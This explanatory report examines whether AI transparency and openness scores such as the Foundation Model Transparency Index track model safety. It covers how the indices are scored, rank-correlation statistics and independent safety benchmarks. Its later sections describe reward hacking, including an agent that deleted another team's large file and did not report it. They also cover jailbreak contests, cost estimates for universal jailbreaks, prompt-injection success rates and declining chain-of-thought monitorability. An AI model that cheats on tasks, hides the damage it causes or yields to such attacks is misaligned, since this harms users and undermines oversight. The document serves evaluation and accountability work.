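# Do Transparency and Openness Scores for AI Models Track Safety?

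## What it means for a transparency or openness score to track safety

A transparency score measures how much an AI developer discloses about a model and its own practices. An openness score measures how freely people outside the company can obtain, use and reproduce a model. University groups and benchmarking firms publish these scores, and policymakers use them. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took its figures on how little developers disclose about risks (47% on average) and mitigations (31%) from the 2024 edition of one index. Readers could easily take a high score to mean that a model is safe.

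Inferring a model's safety from its developer's transparency score requires an argument. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded thirteen companies on their disclosures and gave IBM 95 out of 100. IBM earned that score by publishing nearly everything on a list of 100 items, from the sources of its training data to its protocol for reporting misuse. The list does not cover whether IBM's model refuses to help a fraudster, or whether it still refuses at the tenth attempt.

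A transparency or openness score tracks safety if developers or models with higher scores tend to be safer. Someone who knew only the scores could then guess better than chance which of two developers or models was safer.

### Transparency and openness

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted, by its developer or others, to many uses. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that determine how it responds. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weights model. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, and their models are usually called closed.

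Transparency is about information, while openness is about access to the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's own team, calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. Not everyone uses the words this way. The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines the availability of weights with the transparency of data and methods. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms and sorts models by whether the weights, the data and the training pipeline are public.

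Openness and transparency do not always go together. Writer, a company that keeps its weights closed, is among the three most transparent developers in the 2025 index. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights but score 32 and 26, which is why Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, describes openness as correlated with transparency but not sufficient for it. Even that correlation depends on two companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, both open, average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, a little below the average of about 35 for the eight closed developers. The European Open Source AI Index similarly criticizes Meta for opening little of its Llama models apart from the weights.

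Transparency scores also apply to companies, while openness scores apply to models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model behind each company's grade, such as Granite 3.3 for IBM and o3 for OpenAI. OpenAI is in the middle group for transparency, but o3 gets only 6 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, gets 89 for openness but has no transparency score because the Stanford assessment did not include Ai2.

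### Behaviour, safeguards and harm

"Safety" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean safe behaviour in tests or in use, such as refusing to give dangerous help, resisting manipulation and not cheating on tasks. It can mean the safeguards a company puts around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Or it can mean how much harm people suffer once the model is in use.

A model's behaviour is easy to confuse with the safeguards around it, because most people only encounter the two together. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, ran five open-weights models on local hardware with no filters and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider adds). When asked for help in committing a harm, the models gave substantive help 14.7% of the time with human trafficking and 85.7% of the time with designing surveillance. Bugaud then put the same scenarios to five closed models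 through GitHub's Copilot tool. The highest rate for any model on any topic was 40.4%, and four of the five models never helped with trafficking, corruption, election manipulation or environmental crime. But those answers had passed through the vendor's own instructions and filters, so they describe a product, and nobody can tell from them how much of the caution comes from the model itself.

A transparency score could therefore track a company's safeguards without tracking how its model behaves. Companies earn credit for explaining how they enforce their usage policies or what protections they offer business customers, and a company can do all of that well even if its model misbehaves as soon as the protections are removed. Removing them is easy with open-weights models, since whoever downloads the weights decides whether to run any filter.

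Harm in use also depends on how many people use the model, who they are and what they want from it. A badly behaved model with a few hundred users may do less damage than a well-behaved one with a billion. Harm in use is also the outcome with the least data. Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially opaque about how people use their models and with what effect.

Good disclosure can coincide with worsening safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this "chain of thought" can sometimes catch misbehaviour that isn't visible in the answer alone. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI was the first developer to report how much this monitoring helps as part of a standard release. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, it reported a notable decline in how well the reasoning can be monitored.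 Reporting that decline should raise the model's score on a transparency index, even though the decline itself should lower its score on a safety index.

### Why a score and safety might go together

Part of a transparency score may itself measure safety. Ten of the 100 indicators (scored questions) in the 2025 index concern risks and mitigations, such as whether the developer tested for risks before release or how it protects the weights from theft. Others cover bug bounties, incident reporting and whistleblowers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a scheme for grading model documentation, weights safety more heavily, with 25% of the total for safety evaluation and another 20% for critical risks. A company cannot publish a risk evaluation that it never ran, so these points are some evidence of safety work. They are hardly evidence that the model is safe, because a company can earn the same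 point for reporting alarming findings as for reporting reassuring ones.

The overlap can also arise when a safety score includes measures of transparency. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives ten models a composite safety score that includes transparency and ease of auditing. On its scale from 0 to 1, the four closed models lead the six open-weights ones by about 0.27 on those disclosure measures and by only 0.11 on the behavioural ones. Any correlation between that composite and a transparency index would arise partly because both measure transparency.

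If a transparency score tracks safety only because the index includes safety items, the link should disappear when someone recalculates the index using only its other items, such as energy use and training data. The link should also be stronger for safety documentation than for test results.

Scores may also track safety because of a selection effect, in which safer developers choose to disclose more. A company whose tests went well has good results to publish, and a company with a large safety staff has people to write them up. If selection explains the link, scores should correlate with safety in the first edition of an index, before any score could have changed developers' conduct. The correlation should remain when the safety items are removed from the score, and it should weaken where the law requires every developer to disclose the same things.

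Companies may choose to be transparent for reasons other than safety. Wan and colleagues found that firms selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, and that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Demand for documentation from corporate customers could explain much of this, even if the more transparent companies' models are no safer.

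The remaining possibility is a treatment effect, in which being scored changes what a developer does. A low grade might embarrass a company into testing its models properly, or filling in the form might reveal that nobody had done so. If this happens, a company's models should do better on safety tests after it enters an index, and should improve by more than those of similar companies that nobody scored. A single year's scores cannot show this. Comparing years is also difficult because the Stanford team rewrote its indicators for 2025, so the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 combines changes in the companies with changes in the indicators.

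How a score should be used depends on which of these is at work. If the only link is that safer companies disclose more (selection), scores would help a customer choose a supplier, but a legislator would have no reason to expect that forcing the other companies to disclose would make them safer. If disclosure itself makes companies safer (a treatment effect), the legislator would have that reason, even if today's scores were a poor guide for customers.

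Scoring can also distort how companies act. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) quotes Goodhart's law that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Companies competing for points on a disclosure index may earn them in ways that leave the public no better informed and the models no safer.

### Measuring the link

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), is the usual number for how closely two rankings agree. It uses only the order of the companies and ignores the size of the gaps, which suits scores that have no common unit. Rank *n* companies by transparency, rank them again by safety, and take the difference *d* between each company's two ranks. Then

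$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. (The short formula assumes no ties. Where companies tie, as xAI and Midjourney do at 14 points, each takes the average of the tied ranks and the analyst computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks.)

Here are five invented companies, with an invented safety test that counts how often each company's model refuses harmful requests:

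| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Harmful requests refused | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 88% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 72 | 2 | 93% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 46 | 3 | 81% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 31 | 4 | 60% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 14 | 5 | 74% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. This suggests strong agreement, but with only five companies, one can change ρ a lot. If B, C, D and E came in the same order on both lists, but A came first for transparency and last on the safety test, the squared differences would be 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 20, so ρ would be exactly 0 even though the other four companies agreed perfectly.

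Short lists also produce high values of ρ by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders. Eight of these correlate with a given ranking at 0.8 or higher, and another eight at −0.8 or lower, so a random shuffle gives a result at least as extreme as the one in the table 13% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5%, which with five companies requires a perfect match or a perfect reversal. With seven companies ρ has to reach about 0.79, and with thirteen, the number in the 2025 index, about 0.56. A rule of thumb gives nearly the same thresholds. For unrelated lists, ρ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(*n*−1), and the 5% threshold is about two standard deviations from zero.

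A correlation that misses the significance threshold also proves little. With thirteen companies, a ρ of 0.5 would fall short, yet it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of thirteen companies would fail to detect it more often than not. Splitting the index into its 18 subdomains doesn't help, because correlating each one with a single safety test would, on average, produce about one "significant" result by chance alone.

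Repeating the comparison over several tests helps somewhat. Bugaud ranked the five open-weights models separately in each of seven areas of harm and compared every pair of rankings. None of the 21 correlations was individually significant, but all were positive, with an average of 0.68. Bugaud puts the probability of this happening by chance at under one in two million. That estimate is too low, because the 21 pairs come from the same seven rankings and are not independent. The consistency is still some evidence of a pattern, but more tests on the same five models cannot show whether it holds for other models.

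A strong correlation between a transparency score and a safety test would not establish what the transparency score measures. *Safetywashing* (2024) used Spearman's ρ to compare models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and treated a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability rather than anything distinctive to safety. A transparency score could similarly correlate with a safety test because large, well-funded developers do better on both.

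No published study, as of December 2026, appears to have correlated these indices directly with how models behave. The closest is a table in Ulurmak and Kurban that gives disclosure and behaviour scores for ten models. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 score highest for withstanding 100 attempts to break their refusals, at 0.52 and 0.48, but their transparency scores differ widely, at 0.67 and 0.33. Claude Opus 4.5 has the best disclosure scores overall and scores 0.37 for withstanding the attempts. These figures support few conclusions because many are estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban flag 13 of their 70 basic figures as estimated, and their separate table of sources lists the 100-attempt figure as estimated for eight of the ten models, including both leaders. They offer the exercise as an illustration and recommend reporting disclosure and behaviour separately.

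*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested whether documentation tracks accuracy rather than safety. Four annotators checked 39 items in the documentation of each of the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers then tested the models themselves. Models with fuller documentation were only slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.23 on six of the seven test sets and one indistinguishable from zero on the other. Documentation tracked popularity far better, with a correlation of 0.62 with download rank. The study used 500 models to detect correlations of about 0.2. If transparency and safety are linked about that weakly, a table of thirteen companies will almost never show it.

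## How transparency and openness scores are calculated

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). As of December 2026, the latest edition appears to be the one from December 2025. Artificial Analysis' Openness Index, the European Open Source AI Index and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grade models on openness, and these three schemes and the FMTI overlap less than their names suggest.

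### One hundred yes-or-no questions

To calculate a company's FMTI score, the team answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company has disclosed and gives one point for each yes. Every question has the same weight, as the team told a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil after the index's first edition. A company therefore earns as much for naming the provider of its computing power as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

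The 2025 questions fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers what went into the model, "model" covers the model itself and how the company released it, and "downstream" covers what happens once people use it.

| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with number of indicators | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition 12, compute 9, data properties 5, data processing 3, methods 3, other resources 2 | 9.2 |
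| Model | 30 | Release 8, risks 5, model mitigations 5, model information 4, model access 4, capabilities 4 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Impact 7, post-deployment monitoring 7, usage data 5, downstream mitigations 5, acceptable use policy 5, model behaviour policy 4, accountability 3 | 17.8 |

(This follows the detailed list in Wan and colleagues, which has 19 subdomains, one more than their overview diagram.)

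Each indicator comes with notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. The first indicator covers how a company acquires its training data. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names four methods: using public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data from others and generating synthetic data with models. The scorers considered this a clear disclosure and gave IBM the point.

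### From evidence to a score

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed. They had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. The team itself then wrote reports for six other companies that it considered too significant to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. For these reports it searched company websites, code repositories, model cards (the standard documents that describe a model), research papers and regulatory filings. The index credits a company only for what the company itself has made public, so press coverage didn't count.

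The team also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, run the same search for those six companies. For the average company, the agent missed material that the human searchers had found on 8 indicators but found additional material on 13. People still had to remove irrelevant results. A company that files no report may therefore lose points because the search was incomplete, as well as because it disclosed too little, though the agent will have reduced that problem in 2025. A company that does file can also include information it has never published, such as an organization chart.

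Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond initially, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average score of 40.69. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66.

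A company can earn points for information it doesn't have. A supplier may be the only one who knows some facts, such as how much energy a rented data centre used. Since 2025 the team has given the point if the company says it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. The team generally does the same where a contract forbids disclosure. IBM and Writer both report that they lack usage figures from their business customers, but they still score 80% and 100% on usage data, where the average is 25%.

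### Points for safety disclosure

About a quarter of the index concerns safety. The subdomains on risks (5), model mitigations (5), post-deployment monitoring (7), downstream mitigations (5) and accountability (3) add up to 25 indicators. These subdomains don't match safety exactly. One of the 25 indicators is for giving users a way to send feedback, which has little to do with safety, while the indicator on risk thresholds (the levels of risk at which a company would hold a model back) is in the release subdomain. Adding that indicator and the nine on acceptable use and model behaviour would bring the total to 35.

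Very few of these points require test results, and the results don't have to be good. To satisfy the indicator on risk evaluation, a developer must "evaluate the model's risks prior to its release" and "disclose them concurrent with release." IBM did so with seven scores from a test called ATTAQ, on which higher is safer. They ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, but IBM would still have met the criterion if they had all been 0.2. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model assessed.

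The other indicator that requires safety results covers mitigations: "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" On most of the remaining safety indicators, developers earn points for lists, policies and procedures, such as a taxonomy of risks, a process for reporting vulnerabilities or a policy on whistleblowers.

Even so, most companies earned neither point. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their mitigations worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation, and no company did so for its mitigations.

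### The 2025 scores

The table below gives all thirteen scores. The last column shows each company's points on 22 of the 25 safety-related indicators, calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each subdomain. It omits the three accountability indicators because they don't break those down by company.

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score (of 100) | Safety-related points (of 22) |
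|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | 21 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | 15 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | FMTI team | 46 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | 11 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | 14 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | FMTI team | 32 | 2 |
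| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | FMTI team | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | FMTI team | 18 | 8 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | FMTI team | 14 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | FMTI team | 14 | 2 |

The total is a poor measure even of how much a company discloses about safety. OpenAI ranks seventh overall but second on the safety-related indicators, behind IBM. On the other 78 indicators it has 18 points and ranks tenth. DeepSeek has 30 points on those 78, as many as Anthropic and Google, but ties for last on the safety-related indicators. Across the thirteen companies, the rank correlation between the two parts of the index is about 0.56, which is roughly the threshold for statistical significance with so few companies. The safety-related indicators are therefore better suited than the total to testing whether safety disclosure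 goes with safe behaviour.

Training data and computing power account for much of the spread in the totals. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each. Copyright lawsuits and competition give companies reasons to withhold information about both subjects, and those reasons have little to do with how a model responds to dangerous requests.

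One of the five points that IBM missed is for measuring how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests of its capabilities, and no other company in the index earned it either. The overlap matters because a model that has seen the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) described the latest result as a decline in transparency since 2024. Some companies did disclose less, but the 17-point fall overstates the change.

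In 2023 the team scored ten companies using public information it had found. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and it scored the fourteen that did. Much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. In 2025 the team scored seven companies that submitted reports and six that did not.

About two-thirds of the fall in 2025 comes from the change in which companies the index covers. The new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average 21.5, while the nine that appear in both editions average 49. The changes reported by Wan and colleagues and the index's website imply that those nine averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by five or six points. Some companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

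The remaining fall is hard to interpret because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators, only 9 are unchanged from 2024, while 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new. The team made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Other points became easier to earn. For example, companies now have to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

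The most reliable evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped publishing certain information. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments). Neither company disclosed the same information about its 2025 model. Meta published the categories of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4.

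### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

The Openness Index scores a model from 0 to 3 on each of six components. Two cover availability, which means whether people can get the weights and what the licence lets them do with the weights. The other four cover transparency about how the developer made the model: access to the training data, the licence on that data, disclosure of the training methods, and release of the training code.

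Artificial Analysis defines what each number of points means for every component. For access to weights, a model gets 0 if it is closed and the public cannot reach it through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). It gets 1 if the API hides part of the output (usually the model's raw reasoning), 2 if the API shows all of it, and 3 if anyone can download the weights. For training data, a model gets 3 only if the developer has disclosed all the data needed to reproduce it. The analysts look at everything the developer has published and choose the best-fitting level, so the scores involve some judgement.

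Training has two main phases. Pre-training gives a model its general knowledge from a very large body of text, and post-training turns it into something like a useful assistant. Artificial Analysis scores the data for each phase separately and averages them. If *W* stands for the points for the weights and *L* for their licence, *D* and *D′* for the averaged points for data and data licence, and *M* and *C* for methods and code, then

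$$\text{Openness} = 100 \times \frac{W + L + D + D' + M + C}{18}$$

The table applies the formula to three models: Olmo 3, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 from the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's o3.

| Component | Olmo 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Access to training data | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Licence for training data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
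| Disclosure of methods | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (of 18)** | **16** | **12** | **1** |
| **Score (of 100)** | **89** | **67** | **6** |

Olmo 3 gets all 6 points for availability and 10 of 12 for transparency, or 16 of 18 in total, which gives it a score of 89. It loses two transparency points because anyone who uses its training data commercially has to credit the source. Thirteen other entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard also score 89, with the same points on every listed component, so the index cannot distinguish between the most open models. A model whose developer releases the weights under a permissive licence and discloses nothing else gets 6 of 18 points, or a score of 33.

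No component of the index concerns safety. A model scores the same whether or not its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities or it refuses to help with a crime. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index, it said it was measuring openness "without presuming an 'optimal' score" for any situation, and it named safety as one reason a developer might withhold information. A low score could therefore reflect caution or commercial secrecy, and the score does not show which.

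The access score has some bearing on safety, because monitors can use visible reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 2 points for access and GPT-5.1 gets 1, because Anthropic's API shows the model's reasoning and OpenAI's hides some of it. But the difference is only one point out of 18, and a developer gets that point for showing the reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

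### The European index and the Model Openness Framework

Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld began comparing the openness of chatbots in July 2023, with a table called Opening Up ChatGPT. Its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, also covers models for images, code, video and audio. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) liken openness to press freedom because both are matters of degree and have several parts. They sort their evidence into 15 features in three categories (availability, documentation and access). Visitors to the site can see the evidence behind a model's grade and filter the list for the features they need. A teacher, for example, might want only models with published source code and a scientific paper.

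None of the three categories covers how a model behaves. The site's August 2026 list of models, apparently ordered from most to least open, begins with YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo and ends with Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton. Research groups and public consortia built most of the models near the top. Many of those models are small or old, which would complicate any comparison with safety tests, since a weak model may fail to help with a dangerous request only because it lacks the ability.

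The Model Openness Framework assigns each model a class instead of a number. For a model to reach a class, its developer must release every required component under an open licence, and releasing other components does not make up for a missing one. The lowest, Class III ("Open Model"), requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the code for training and testing, and Class I ("Open Science") adds the training data.

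Someone who doesn't know that the numbering runs downwards could mistake Class III for the top class. IBM's product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, advertises Granite's Class III status as something few other developers have achieved, and also mentions IBM's first place on FMTI. A customer visiting a page with that title is probably looking for evidence that Granite is safe, but both results are evidence about what IBM has released and disclosed.

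The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a pass-or-fail definition for AI that requires a detailed description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such description in any of the sixteen notable open releases it checked. A release that fails this definition can still earn a third or more of the points on the Openness Index.

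### Where the scores disagree

DeepSeek and Alibaba rank low on FMTI despite publishing their weights because open weights are only one of its 100 indicators. If a developer with a permissive licence withdrew its weights and offered the model only through an API that showed the full output, it would lose one point directly on FMTI. On the Openness Index, it would lose one of its three points for access and all three for the licence, which together are worth 22 points out of 100.

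DeepSeek lost most of its FMTI points on subjects that an openness index doesn't cover. It earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model and 44% of those for computing power, where it ranked third. But it earned none for usage data, impact, post-deployment monitoring or downstream mitigations. Alibaba had the same result as DeepSeek on 88 of the 100 indicators.

OpenAI has the opposite profile. It scores much higher on FMTI than on the Openness Index, even though both assessed o3. Nearly half of its 35 FMTI points come from the safety-related indicators, and at most three come from the upstream domain, the part of FMTI most like an openness index. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI no credit for describing its risk tests or its vulnerability reporting, since neither would help anyone rebuild o3.

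IBM scores three times as high as DeepSeek on FMTI, but the European index lists DeepSeek-R1 a few places above IBM's Granite. The comparison is imperfect because FMTI scored Granite 3.3 and the European index scored Granite 4.0, but the disagreement probably has more to do with what each index measures. IBM earned FMTI points for reporting its energy and water use, its organization chart and what it spent on the model (about $10 million). Outsiders can learn a good deal about IBM from these disclosures, but the disclosures don't make Granite any easier to obtain, study or modify.

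Scores also differ because a company can release some models openly and keep others closed. FMTI assesses one flagship model per company, so OpenAI's score depends on o3. The European index has separate entries for OpenAI's open-weights GPT OSS and its speech recognition model Whisper, which ranks fairly high. In the same index, Meta's speech recognition model Omnilingual ASR ranks near the top, far above Llama 4, the model FMTI used to score Meta. The choice of model also affected Mistral's FMTI score, because the FMTI team assessed an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Ai2's Olmo models have no FMTI score because FMTI excludes non-profit developers.

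A finding about one of these scores may therefore not apply to another. OpenAI ranks above DeepSeek on FMTI, but any model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, gets at least 17 on the Openness Index, which puts it above OpenAI's o3. If OpenAI's model did better than DeepSeek's on a safety test, the result would be equally good evidence that safety increases with transparency and that it decreases with openness.

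## How safe behaviour is measured, and how far the tests can be trusted

Checking whether a transparency or openness score tracks safety requires safety results that don't depend on what developers chose to publish. Until recently, few existed. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks released since 2018, and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. Developers that reported safety results mostly used a few tests of their own choosing, so outsiders could rarely compare two companies directly. Even the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) published results for five models without naming them.

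Kaiyom and colleagues put 24 models through the same five tests, and their leaderboard has since grown to 81 models. Two of the five tests are now saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's entries *HarmBench* and *XSTest*, which means that scores have bunched near the top and the remaining differences are not very informative. The leaderboard's version of HarmBench is also easier than the original, because the harmful requests are stated plainly, whereas HarmBench's designers disguised them with 16 methods of attack. A model can learn to refuse openly malicious requests in familiar wording and still help when they are disguised.

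### Four public tests

Four other tests, all run by organizations other than the developers, could serve as the measure of safety. They are Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the Safety Index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the leaderboard in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and AILuminate, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

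| Test | What it covers | Score | Models | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | 17 benchmarks, including cheating on tasks, hidden instructions, and chemical and biological misuse | Share of runs in which the agent cheats, or chance that an attack succeeds | 20 for cheating, 54 for misuse | Gray Swan, a security startup that pays for the public tests and sells private ones |
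| Safety Index (December 2026) | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | Mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusal | 56 | Artificial Analysis, with industry partners |
| AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026) | Strength of safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Estimated cost of finding a reliable attack | 4 | FAR.AI, a research nonprofit |
| AILuminate | Unsafe answers to single prompts | Grades from Poor to Excellent | Large systems and smaller "value" systems | MLCommons, an industry consortium that its members fund |

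Gray Swan's cheating benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data.

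The cheating score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the other 24 would get 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the data) of 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark can distinguish a 4% cheating rate from a 50% rate, but it can't reliably rank models that are a few points apart.

For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards within one attempt. These figures look reassuringly small for the best models, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

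$$1-(1-p)^k$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's one-attempt rate for chemical misuse is 1.4%. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an approach that failed once will often fail again and an attacker can also learn from failure. The one-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, though it is useful for comparing models. Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

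Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests, in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

Artificial Analysis built its Safety Index from four public evaluations and one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as attacks on computer systems and the sexual abuse of children, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Later editions may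 cover deception and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear).

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weights models on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate a motivated attacker who would leave the filters off. As in Bugaud's comparison, only the closed models keep their safeguards, so a difference between the two groups shows what an attacker could get from each, but not which models behave better.

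FAR.AI tests safeguards by estimating how much it would cost an attacker to get past them. Its researchers split known attacks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They looked for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one. The estimates ranged from $58 for an attack that worked in every area on the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, on which the team found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI warns that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

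Four models are too few to establish a correlation, since their ranking would either perfectly match or perfectly reverse a transparency ranking one time in twelve by chance. FAR.AI's results can show that a particular transparent company has weak or strong safeguards, but they can't establish a pattern across companies.

AILuminate grades a system by comparing it with reference models. A grade of "Good" means that the system gives unsafe answers about as often as the reference, so the grade shows relative safety but little about absolute risk. Many systems also tie because there are only five grades. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark uses artificial single prompts and doesn't test long conversations. It also acknowledges substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, from errors by the models that judge the answers, and from systems that answer the same prompt differently each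 time.

Some of the testers also have ties to the companies they test. Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it tests, on 12 more benchmarks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on a public contest in attacking AI agents, include employees of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Artificial Analysis chose which harms to cover partly based on what its industry partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AI21 Labs, said concerned them most. These ties don't show that anyone has altered a result, but they could influence which dangers are tested.

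### Safety is more than one quantity

A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, the seven best models are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 4 models follow with rates between 8.0% and 19.5%. The order changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an agent will read. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

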